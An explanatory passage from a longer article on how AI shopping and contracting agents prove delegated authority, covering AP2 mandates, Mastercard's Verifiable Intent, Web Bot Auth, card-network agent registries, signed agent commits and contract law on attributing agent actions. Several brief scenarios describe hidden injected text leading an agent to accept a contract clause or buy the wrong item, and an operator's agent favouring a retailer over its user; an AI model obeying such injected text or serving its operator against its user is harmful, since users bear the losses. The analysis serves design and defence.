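The processor confirms that the payment mandate in the token contains the same *h* as Harbour's order and that Ana's two open mandates belong together. If a verifier doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must treat that limit as failed. It can then request Ana's direct approval.

(The documentation could be clearer about amounts. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets it at 100.50. Two programs that read the field differently would disagree by a factor of a hundred.)

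### What each party gets to see

Ana may not want Harbour to know where else she shops. AP2 uses a technique called selective disclosure, in which the signed mandate contains a hash of each permitted shop instead of its name:

d = H(salt, shop)

The salt is a random number that stops anyone from guessing the shop by hashing likely names. Ana's signature covers the hashes. When the agent buys from Harbour, it reveals Harbour's name and salt. Harbour's software then recalculates *d* and finds it in the mandate, but sees only a hash for Northgate. The trusted surface can add dummy hashes to hide the number of shops as well.

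The $149.99 ceiling is in the payment mandate, which is not meant for the merchant. This protects Ana, because a shop that knew she would pay that much would have little reason to charge her $139. The protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments, since processors check payment mandates.

Because the information is divided, each party can enforce only some of Ana's limits. Only Harbour checks that the agent is buying an item Ana permitted, and Harbour profits from the sale. A dishonest shop could skip the check and ship whatever the agent ordered. Ana could prove this afterwards, because what she received wouldn't be on her signed list of item numbers, but nobody else in the transaction could stop it.

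### When limits depend on what has already happened

A verifier can check a limit like "at most $149.99" by looking only at the current payment, but some limits depend on earlier payments. For example, an open payment mandate can allow one payment a month for up to twelve months, or set a total budget of $1,000. Checking either limit requires a record of earlier payments, which the warrants of the 1990s did not require. A merchant sees only its own sales, so the credential provider or the card network has to keep that record.

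The problem arises even when Ana wants only one pair, because orders from Harbour and Northgate would each satisfy her limits. Under AP2's rules, an agent may not reuse an open mandate unless it gets a receipt showing that the verifier rejected the first attempt. Credential providers and networks may refuse a second purchase, but the rules do not require them to. The main safeguard is therefore on the agent's side, ideally in ordinary code that controls use of the key and that the language model cannot override.

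### What the signatures could settle in a dispute

If Ana disputes the charge, the card network can gather the mandates and receipts, recalculate the hashes and repeat the original checks. This would make several arguments easy to settle. If Ana denies having sent an agent shopping, the open mandates show that someone approved the task with her key. If she remembers setting a limit of $130, the network can see that the limit she signed was $149.99. If Harbour delivers another model, its signature on *J* shows what it agreed to sell. If it charges $159, the closed payment mandate shows that the agreed price was $139.

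The mandates would not help settle a complaint from Ana that Northgate was selling the same shoe for $129 that night. Her agent stayed within the limits, and no signed object contains Northgate's price. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so someone could write one for "the cheaper of the two shops", but the verifier would still need a reliable source for the other shop's price. For "the cheapest flight to Tokyo", it would need reliable prices from hundreds of sellers.

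AP2's designers sometimes overstate what a mandate proves. The documentation's FAQ includes the question of what prevents an agent from hallucinating and making a wrong purchase. Their answer is that transactions rest on proof of intent, such as a mandate the user has signed. This is convincing when Ana signs the closed mandate herself, but when her agent signs it, her signature covers only the limits. Elsewhere in the documentation, the designers make the more defensible claim that enforcing the limits caps the damage even if the model chooses badly.

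AP2 also doesn't determine who bears a loss, because it leaves dispute resolution to the card networks. And it allows the company that supplies the agent to sign the open mandates in the user's place, once the user has consented. In that case, the evidence that Ana approved anything is only as reliable as the company's claim that she did.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent may want to give part of a job to another agent, as in the Tokyo example, where a second agent made the booking. The usual rule is that an agent may pass on less authority than it received, but never more. In IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), each party that passes authority on gives the next one a smaller grant than its own. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This document is an individual's draft, which anyone may submit.)

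Say that Ana's limits permit a set of purchases *W₁*, and that her agent gives a second agent the set *W₂*. The rule requires *W₂* to lie entirely within *W₁*. A verifier can enforce this without comparing the two sets of rules, by testing the actual purchase *m* against both:

m ∈ W₁ ∩ W₂

If Ana's agent mistakenly gives the second agent a limit of $300, a $180 purchase is within the second agent's limit but still exceeds Ana's. Likewise, the earliest expiry in the chain applies. AP2's rules already require the verifier to test the purchase against every limit in every open mandate it receives, but version 0.2 does not include delegation between agents.

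Narrowing works less well for limits on totals. Suppose Ana sets a budget of $150, and her agent authorises two other agents to spend $100 each. Each has less authority than Ana granted, but together they can spend $200. To prevent this, a verifier has to recognise that both grants come from the same mandate and count all the spending against the original $150.

Agents in different organisations may describe permissions differently. South and colleagues imagine a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a structured version of the request, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset called "transactions2025". Either the user or the first agent then approves it. Letting the agent approve it is more convenient, but then no person has checked that the structured version is as narrow as the user intended.

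### What Mastercard's Verifiable Intent adds

In March 2026 Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a credential format that it had developed with Google. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a record that links identity, intent and action. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), arranges these in three layers:

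| Layer | Signer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of her card, and the public key of her device | About a year |
| 2 | User | Either a final purchase, or limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| 3 | Agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final checkout, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

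The second and third layers closely resemble AP2's open and closed mandates, including the hash that links payment and checkout. The first layer is the more useful addition. AP2 gives verifiers several ways to decide whether to trust the key behind an open mandate. With Verifiable Intent, the verifier always has the credential provider's signature tying that key to a cardholder, and can follow the chain from the agent to Ana to the company that stands behind her card. Because the third layer expires quickly, a thief who intercepts the agent's final approval also has only about five minutes to use it.

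Mastercard acknowledges that software can enforce only some limits. Verifiers check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are informational. If Ana's mandate said "blue" and the agent bought a red pair, a verifier would have to reject the purchase only if the two colours had different item numbers and she had permitted just one of them.

Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent — environment*, point out another gap: the existing limits describe the transaction but not the circumstances around it, such as whether the venue is open. They propose a new family of limits to cover those circumstances.

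It is also unclear how limits set in advance would fit European payment law, which generally requires the customer's approval to be tied to a specific amount and payee. Ana approved a ceiling and a list of two shops. Mastercard's specification does not claim to comply with those rules.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap a good deal in practice. Nishant Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says that AP2 defines how people create and share their intent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. But AP2's mandates are already signed evidence, and both designs use the same credential format. A shop that had to support both would repeat many of the same checks, which is a good argument for merging them.

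### Where the standards stand

That task has gone to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people log in without a password. It announced two pieces of work on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A new group will study how users can securely delegate actions to agents. Its chairs at launch came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, according to the FIDO Alliance. An existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, will write specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent is a FIDO standard yet, and the payments group may change both.

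EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The draft includes "Intent Services", which would let the parties to a payment register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo may also develop a way to identify agents and a signal to banks that an agent was involved.

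In AP2, the agent carries the mandates from one party to the next. With a register of this kind, a bank could look up Ana's limits without depending on her agent to deliver them. But whoever runs the register could learn what many people are planning to buy.

Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their agent protocols interoperable, as McConvey (2026) reported in September in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. The FIDO Alliance and a European project called WE BUILD hope to use the EU's digital identity wallets as a basis for trust in agents, according to McConvey (2026) in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*. Such a wallet could in principle provide a trusted statement of whose key signed the limits, which Verifiable Intent gets from the card provider.

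For now, a shop can't assume that every agent will have the same kind of mandate. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how to confirm it, remains unresolved. Consumers are also hesitant to let agents pay. PYMNTS found that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise a payment.

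### The same design for a contract

Nothing about two signatures is specific to payments. Take the manufacturer whose agent is negotiating a year of packaging deliveries. The purchasing manager could sign an open mandate with limits like these:

- one of three named suppliers
- at most €0.42 per box
- between 20,000 and 30,000 boxes a month
- a term of no more than twelve months
- German law
- the agent's public key, and an expiry date two weeks away

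The packaging company would sign the final contract, as Harbour signed its checkout. The agent would then sign a closed mandate containing the contract's hash. The packaging company would check the mandate against the manager's limits before relying on it.

Software can test all of these limits if the contract states the values in labelled fields. But a program that reads only those fields will miss terms written in prose. For example, it would approve a contract with a price field of €0.42 even if clause 14 lets the supplier raise prices every quarter. Limits such as "no unusual liability terms" are even harder to test, because lawyers disagree about what is unusual.

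One solution is for the manager to approve a standard contract in advance and put its hash in the mandate, leaving the agent to fill in only the supplier, price, quantity and dates. Checking the wording is then as reliable as checking Ana's item numbers. But this works only if the packaging company accepts the manufacturer's wording, and negotiations are often about that wording. If the supplier changes a clause, the hash no longer matches and the contract has to go back to a person. The Legal Context Protocol, a project that builds on Verifiable Intent, would add limits on terms, jurisdiction and where disputes are heard to the layer the user signs. It would then be easy to check that a contract names a permitted court, but still hard to check that a rewritten warranty is acceptable.

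Contracts also lack a third party to check the limits privately. The credential provider checks Ana's $149.99 limit, so Harbour doesn't have to see it. The packaging company would have to check the manufacturer's limits itself, and would learn that the agent may pay up to €0.42, which the manufacturer wouldn't want a supplier to know during a negotiation. A neutral signing service could check the limits and confirm only that the contract meets them. Cryptographic methods could also prove that a number is below a hidden ceiling, but they would make the system more complicated for both companies.

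Under the eIDAS Regulation, only a natural person can be a signatory, so the manager's signature on the mandate could qualify as an advanced signature but the agent's signature on the contract could not. A company that needs the stronger legal status for the contract would still have to ask her to sign it.

### The same design for an email

The mandate might allow the sales manager's agent to send at most fifty messages a day from her address to existing customers, until Friday. The agent would sign each message with its own key and attach the mandate. The customer would see that an agent wrote the message and that the manager had allowed it to write to customers.

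Some permissions of this kind already exist in draft form. In IETF's *AIP* (2026), another individual's draft, a user can let an agent read email without letting it send any. Recipients, times, numbers of messages and the presence of attachments are all easy to test. (The daily maximum again requires someone to keep count, and here it would have to be the manager's own mail server, since each customer sees only a few of the messages.)

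However, almost everything that could go wrong is in the text. The manager doesn't want the agent to promise a delivery on 12 March that the factory can't make, reveal another customer's prices or offend anyone. She could require the agent to put any promised date in a separate field and have software check it against the factory's schedule. The software would catch a wrong date in the field, but not a sentence in the text such as "we can probably do it sooner".

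The customer also has less reason to check the mandate than a card company does. A card company that ignores a spending limit may have to refund the money, so it has a reason to build software that checks the limit. A customer who receives an email with a delivery date usually wants to know only whether the date is right. Ordinary mail programs don't check mandates, and a signed permission to email customers wouldn't show her whether the manager knew about 12 March.

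## Third view: the company that runs the agent should vouch for it

Ana's mandate helps a shop only if the shop has software to check it and some reason to trust the key behind it. Most shops have never heard of Ana, but they may well have heard of the company that runs her agent. On the third view, the operator's signature is therefore the useful one, and it means roughly "this is our agent, acting for our customer". The shop then only has to recognise the company and decide how far to trust it, rather than judge a stranger's permission.

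Most people already rely on signatures of this sort without noticing, because companies put them on nearly all business email.

### Email: does the domain sign, or the person?

The signature in question is called DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail. When the sales manager's message about 12 March leaves her employer's mail server, the server hashes the body and then signs that hash together with some of the header fields, such as the sender's address:

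b = Sign(sk_D, H(headers, H(body)))

The key *sk_D* belongs to the employer's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The customer's mail server looks up the matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names and uses it to check *b*. If *b* is valid, the domain's owner has taken some responsibility for the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts in transit. DKIM doesn't identify the person who wrote the message.

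With S/MIME and PGP, two older systems, the key belongs to a person. An authority issues each S/MIME user a certificate that ties her key to her email address. PGP users generate their own keys and either exchange them directly or vouch for one another's. In both cases, the customer's mail program shows that the manager herself signed.

Now suppose that her agent writes the message. The DKIM signature is as accurate as before, because it only shows that the message came through the company's server. An S/MIME or PGP signature still passes the check too, but the customer will probably take it to mean that the manager vouches for the 12 March date, which she may never have seen. If the agent has access to her inbox, it may even be able to get the certificate without her, because some authorities issue one to anyone who can read a code sent to the address.

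The company that vouches for an email isn't always the one that runs the agent. If the agent works through the manager's own mailbox, her employer's server signs the email, and the operator's name may not appear. If the agent writes from the operator's domain, the customer can tell who runs it but has less reason to believe that it speaks for the manufacturer.

### Code: what "Verified" means on an agent's commit

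GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, runs the Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks in the background. Since April 2026 the agent has signed every commit it makes, and the commits carry GitHub's green "Verified" badge. GitHub says in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* that the badge gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it.

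Copilot appears as the author of each commit, and the person who set the task appears as co-author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, each commit message also links to the agent's session logs, so that a reviewer can look up why the agent made a change. A git signature covers the whole commit message, including the co-author's name and the link, but it doesn't cover the logs themselves, so a reviewer has to trust GitHub to keep them intact.

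GitHub also shows "Verified" when a commit carries a signature from a key that a developer has registered to her account. If an agent on her laptop can use that key, its commits get the same badge:

| | Copilot's own commit | Agent's commit with the developer's key |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | Verified | Verified |
| Author shown | Copilot | The developer |
| Sign that an agent was involved | Yes | None, unless someone adds it |
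| Record of the session | Linked logs | None, unless someone adds it |
| What a reader can conclude | GitHub's agent made this change after the named person set it a task | Someone or something able to use her key signed this change |

Copilot's version is clearly the more honest of the two. It still gives no evidence that the developer read the code, so it could not replace the kernel's sign-off.

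It also changes what some projects' rules achieve. GitHub lets a project refuse unsigned commits, so the agent couldn't work in projects with that setting until it could sign. Maintainers who turned the setting on because they wanted a human key-holder behind every change now need a separate rule that requires human review.

### Web Bot Auth: signing each request to a website

Before an agent can buy anything, it needs access to the shop's website. Many websites block automated visitors and have had trouble telling a customer's agent from a scraper, because a program can give a false name and an internet address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it to many customers.

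Web Bot Auth gives agents a name that a website can check. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the current version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They work at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and at Google. Their document is an IETF working group draft, so it is a step further along than the individual drafts on delegation, but it is not yet a standard.

Suppose that a company called Oakline runs Ana's agent. A visit to Harbour Shoes would go like this:

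1. Oakline publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs a short text that contains Harbour's domain, Oakline's address, the times at which the signature begins and expires, a hash of the public key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, the list of what it covers, and Oakline's address.
4. Harbour's server fetches the key from Oakline's address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
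5. Harbour decides whether to let the agent in.

Harbour must check that the key comes from the address the agent named. Otherwise an attacker could publish his own key, wait for Harbour to store it, and sign requests with it while naming Oakline's address. The signatures would match a key Harbour had stored, and Oakline would get the blame with no way to detect the impersonation.

A correctly verified signature proves that the holder of a key published at Oakline's address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't identify the agent's operator, rule out bad intentions or show that anybody authorised the request. Harbour may have good reasons to associate the address with a reputable company, but they have to come from something other than the signature.

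The minimum signature doesn't cover much of the request either. It is tied to Harbour's site, but anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. If Oakline's agent signed only the minimum, its signature would be valid for an order of one pair of shoes or ten. An agent can also sign the page address and a hash of the request's contents, but the draft doesn't require it to.

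The draft deliberately leaves out the user. Its designers warn that a key tied to a particular human would let websites track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a company or a role. This is sensible for browsing, since Ana shouldn't have to identify herself to look at a pair of shoes.

### Visa's list of approved agents

A payment needs more than a way to identify the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, and Mastercard's similar Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth for identification. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes what the card networks added to Web Bot Auth, with help from Cloudflare.

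The main addition is that developers register their agents with Visa or Mastercard, which puts the agents' public keys in its directory. A shop that finds a key in Visa's directory knows that Visa has approved the agent, so it doesn't need its own opinion of Oakline. The signature must also include a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is a value the agent uses only once. If Cloudflare sees the same nonce again, it rejects the request as a copy.

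An agent can also send the shop information about its user. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says that, with the consumer's consent, this can include loyalty numbers, email addresses, phone numbers and references to a card the shop already has on file. The shop can use these to recognise a returning customer or fill in the checkout form.

Visa tells merchants that they can verify from the signature that an agent "is legitimate and has the user's permission to act". The signature can show that the agent is legitimate, if that means Visa has registered it, but it can't show that the user gave permission. The agent signs with its own key, so the signature shows only that a registered agent claims to have Ana's permission. A shop might reasonably accept that claim from a company with a reputation to lose, but it would be trusting the company, without proof from Ana.

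### A payment token with limits

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol takes a different approach to the payment itself. When a user approves a purchase, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider, together with an allowance. The provider returns a token, OpenAI passes it to the merchant, and the merchant uses it to take the payment. The example in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* contains these limits:

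| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | one_time | The merchant can use the token once |
| Maximum amount | 10000, in US cents | The charge can't exceed $100 |
| Merchant | acme_corp | No other shop can use it |
| Checkout session | cs_123 | It works only for this checkout |
| Expiry | The last second of 2025 | It stops working by itself |

A thief can do very little with this token, but none of its fields describes the goods. The token contains the number of a checkout session, and the merchant keeps the authoritative record of its contents, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). If Harbour swapped Ana's size 9 for a size 8 at the same price, the token would still work, whereas in AP2 the hash of the checkout would no longer match.

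The request for the token is also weak evidence for outsiders. At Adyen, a payment processor that supports the protocol, the request carries an HMAC, a code made with a secret that Adyen and the sender share. Adyen can tell that the request is genuine, but it could have made the same code itself, so a court wouldn't accept the code as proof that the sender made the request. Meunier and Major ban shared secrets from Web Bot Auth partly for this reason.

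### AP2's list of trusted providers

AP2 also allows for the third view. A verifier can accept mandates signed with the user's own credential, or it can keep a list of agent providers it trusts and accept mandates signed with their keys. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, likewise describes signing with a key held by a trusted agent provider as one of two options.

If Harbour and the credential provider both had Oakline on their lists, Ana would still see the terms on her phone and approve them, but Oakline's key would sign the open mandates instead of hers. The limits and the checks on the price and item number would be the same. Ana would not need her own key, and Harbour would not need to find out whether a key was Ana's.

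In a dispute where Ana remembered setting a ceiling of $130 but the mandate listed $149.99, the card network would have only Oakline's signature to support the higher figure. Oakline wrote the software that recorded her choice, signed the result, and would be at fault if the record was wrong.

### Getting the systems to recognise one another

An operator gains less from registering if it has to register separately with every network. A shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework from Ant International, Mastercard and Visa could help. It builds on Visa's protocol, Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol and Verifiable Intent. Gordon (2026) reported in *'Know your agent'* that the companies are collaborating through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Each company will keep its own approval and risk procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI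 agent trust framework* (2026). So Mastercard might recognise an agent that Visa has registered and still turn down its payment.

Other groups are working on related problems. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file in which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose, keys and expected number of requests. Meta and Sierra are working with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others on an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth, which makes it the most likely common layer for identifying agents, whatever happens to the payment formats built on it.

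### Why verifiers like it

This approach is attractive because it can be adopted quickly. A few companies run the agents that most people use, so a shop that recognises those companies can serve a great many customers. Visa designed its protocol to require minimal changes by merchants, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, and a shop that uses Cloudflare can leave the checking to Cloudflare. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, notes that Visa announced live purchases by agents across Europe in July, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard has enabled all its European issuers for Agent Pay.

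In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet on the same principle for some subscribers in the United States, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises businesses that they can use their existing systems to take payments from agents. The agent never gets the user's actual card details, and every purchase has to pass a security check.

Another advantage is that a shop like Harbour can report a misbehaving agent to Oakline, a company with staff, money and a reason to protect its reputation. Oakline can also see patterns that no single user could. If the same malicious web page misleads five hundred of its agents in an afternoon, Oakline can warn the shops or stop the agents, while each user would know about only one odd purchase.

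An operator that vouches for its agent gives users someone to complain to and puts its own reputation at risk, but whether it must also cover any loss depends on contracts and the law. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, for example, the merchant and its payment provider remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a complaint). OpenAI passes on the payment token but is not the seller.

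### What the operator can't vouch for

The main objection is that the signature shows where a request came from, not what the user agreed to. Birch calls the card networks' systems good steps, but points out that a merchant learns from them only that an agent is registered. They don't by themselves provide portable, legally recognised proof of who is behind the agent and what that person has authorised. If an injected instruction led Ana's agent to buy the wrong shoes, Oakline's signature would still be accurate, because the request did come from its agent.

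A shop selling a $139 pair of shoes can accept this gap because it can take a return. The packaging company, however, needs to know that the manufacturer is bound for a year. It cannot rely on Oakline's word that an agent is "acting for" the manufacturer, because Oakline has no power to bind the manufacturer. Birch similarly calls a business customer's agent credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority behind it starts with a shell company.

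Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a mandate signed by the user doesn't settle the matter either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, about agent payment protocols in general, that even a signed shopping basket doesn't show that the contents match what the person asked for. The operator at least has the conversation in which Ana asked for the shoes, and can produce it if she complains. This is useful evidence, although it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. The reply works for vague wishes such as "the cheapest flight" but not for simple limits, because a $149.99 ceiling signed by Ana is better evidence of what she agreed to than Oakline's record of the same number.

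This view also favours large operators. Meunier and Major want their protocol to serve "small and large agents", and technically anyone with a website can publish a key without prior arrangement with the sites the agent visits. But a new address has no reputation, and they leave others to decide how an agent earns trust. The card networks will make many of those decisions. According to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact.

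Supporters can answer that card networks have always decided whom to admit, and that a shared framework would let a small operator register once instead of many times. That would help a start-up but do little for someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer, because she has no company to vouch for her. A shop that accepts only known operators would turn her agent away even if she had signed every limit on it herself.

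## Fourth view: the signature is the user's, whatever produced it

On the fourth view, an agent is an instrument, like a stamp or a fax machine, and whoever uses it must honour what it signs. The user's responsibility is enough, even if no company vouches for the agent. The packaging company only has to trace the signature to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to find out whether a person read the contract, what limits the agent had or who runs it.

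This view comes from lawyers rather than engineers, and much of it is already law. A good deal of that law dates from before language models, when automated contracting meant a program that reordered stock or took book orders.

### American law: the agent as a tool

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A shopping agent easily fits UETA's definition of an electronic agent, which is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual".

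Under section 9, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person", which the other side can prove in any manner. The drafters' official comments give three cases in which the signature is the buyer's: she types her name on an emailed order, an employee types it for her with authority, or her computer issues an order because stock has run low. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing a signature to a machine.

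A valid digital signature is good evidence under section 9, but it isn't conclusive. If a thief copied the manufacturer's key and signed a contract with it, the manufacturer could try to show that the signature was not its act. That would be harder to show if a stranger's hidden text had misled the manufacturer's agent into signing, because the manufacturer's own tool would have made the signature with permission to use the key.

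Section 14 deals with the objection that a contract requires intent and a machine has none. It lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the comments, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". That made sense for a company that set up its own ordering software. But Oakline programs the shopping agent that Ana uses, and the two may want different things. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that programs its agent to favour a preferred retailer, even when the user could get a better deal elsewhere.

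The drafters anticipated some of this. They wrote that a tool "has no independent volition of its own", but that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically". If that happened, they said, courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

Under section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act, which Justia reproduces, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section doesn't specify when an action is attributable, so a court has to look to UETA or ordinary contract law.

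### UNCITRAL's Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, with language models in mind. The Model Law is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input.

Under Article 7, the parties follow any procedure they have agreed on for deciding who an action belongs to. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that. In the guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) advises courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the example of Ana's shoes, these factors mostly point to Ana, though Oakline controls many of the settings.

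The guide distinguishes attribution from authentication and liability, which people often confuse with it. Authentication establishes that a message came from a certain party, and a digital signature helps to do this. Liability determines who pays if something goes wrong. Article 7 leaves liability to other law, and also leaves open any claim a user may have against the company that supplied the system.

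Some European lawyers demand more before holding a user to an agent's click. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* says the click binds the user only if the agent acts under a mandate enforceable against third parties and the seller has followed the rules for online contracts, such as letting the user review and correct the order. *Artificial Acceptance* (2026), by the UK law firm Cripps, adds that a seller must bring its terms sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract is formed. It is unclear whether showing them to the buyer's agent would count.

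### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas to language models. The closest case so far is a dispute over website access rather than over a contract. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

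The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August 2026. The judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The customer, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers.

The result depended partly on how the assistant was built. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assistant worked through the customer's own device, with no direct connection between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. Stockopedia reported that Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different description at the hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters. That description would fit better if an operator kept the user's signing key on its own server.

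The judges stressed that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. So the case supports the fourth view only by analogy. It also shows how the view can harm users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what users' legal position is if Perplexity is not liable. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

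### A clause the manager would have refused

Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts the packaging company's terms at €0.42 a box, including clause 14, which lets the supplier raise the price every quarter. The purchasing manager would never have agreed to that clause. After three months the price rises to €0.49, which costs the manufacturer an extra €1,750 a month on 25,000 boxes. Can the manufacturer get out of clause 14 if the law of a US state with UETA applies?

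Attribution won't help. The manufacturer deployed the agent to make contracts, and section 14 rules out the argument that no human read the clause.

The manufacturer might also argue that the agent had no authority to accept such a clause. Under agency law, a principal who gave no actual authority can still be bound if its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. This is called apparent authority. A private instruction such as "no price increases" doesn't protect the manufacturer if it presented the agent as its buyer and the supplier never saw the instruction. These rules are about people and companies, however, and UETA treats software as a tool. A court might apply the rules by analogy, or decide they are unnecessary because everything the tool does is already the user's act.

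The choice between applying agency rules and treating the agent as a tool matters if the agent sent the supplier a signed mandate with a ceiling of €0.42. Under agency rules, the supplier could hardly believe that the agent was free to accept a clause allowing €0.49. If the agent is a tool, the mandate is still useful as evidence of what the supplier knew.

The manufacturer could also plead mistake. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. But the drafters limited this to human errors, so it doesn't cover errors made by a person's own agent.

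Another part of section 10 is more promising for companies. If both sides agree to use a procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of any error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the two companies had agreed that the supplier would check each contract against the manager's signed limits. If the supplier skipped the check and the contract had a wrong price that the check would have caught, the manufacturer would have a good argument for avoiding that price. Such an agreement would give suppliers a reason to check mandates, which they otherwise lack.

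In all other cases, the general law of mistake applies. American courts rarely release a party from a contract because of a mistake that only it made. They are more willing if the other side caused the mistake, or knew or had reason to know of it. They are less willing if the mistaken party knowingly took the risk, as a manager arguably does by letting a language model accept contracts the manager has not read. A poor bargain does not count as a mistake, so this law does not help a user whose agent interpreted clause 14 correctly and accepted it.

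Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which countries may leave out, has a similar test. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions must hold. The outcome for clause 14 would probably depend on why the agent accepted it:

| Why the agent accepted clause 14 | What the packaging company knew | Probable result |
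|---|---|---|
| It thought the clause acceptable | Nothing unusual | The manufacturer must honour the clause |
| It misread the clause as a limit on increases | Nothing unusual | The same, except in extreme cases |
| It misread the clause | The manager had said last month that she never accepts price increases | The manufacturer has a good chance of escaping |
| Hidden text in the supplier's draft told it to accept | The supplier had put the text there | The manufacturer can escape, and may have a claim for fraud |
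| Hidden text on a stranger's website misled it | Nothing unusual | The manufacturer must honour the clause and can try to sue the stranger |

The last result is harsh, but courts treat deceived humans much the same way. Proskauer reports that in *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), the court held a scam victim to the arbitration clause in terms the victim had accepted at a cryptocurrency machine. When an outsider has deceived one of two innocent parties, contract law usually protects the party that relied on the signature.

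### Writing the rule into the contract

Companies that trade with each other regularly can settle this in advance by contract rather than leave it to the courts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses they can adopt. The European Law Institute (ELI) is drafting the terms with UNCITRAL and has not approved the May 2026 working draft.

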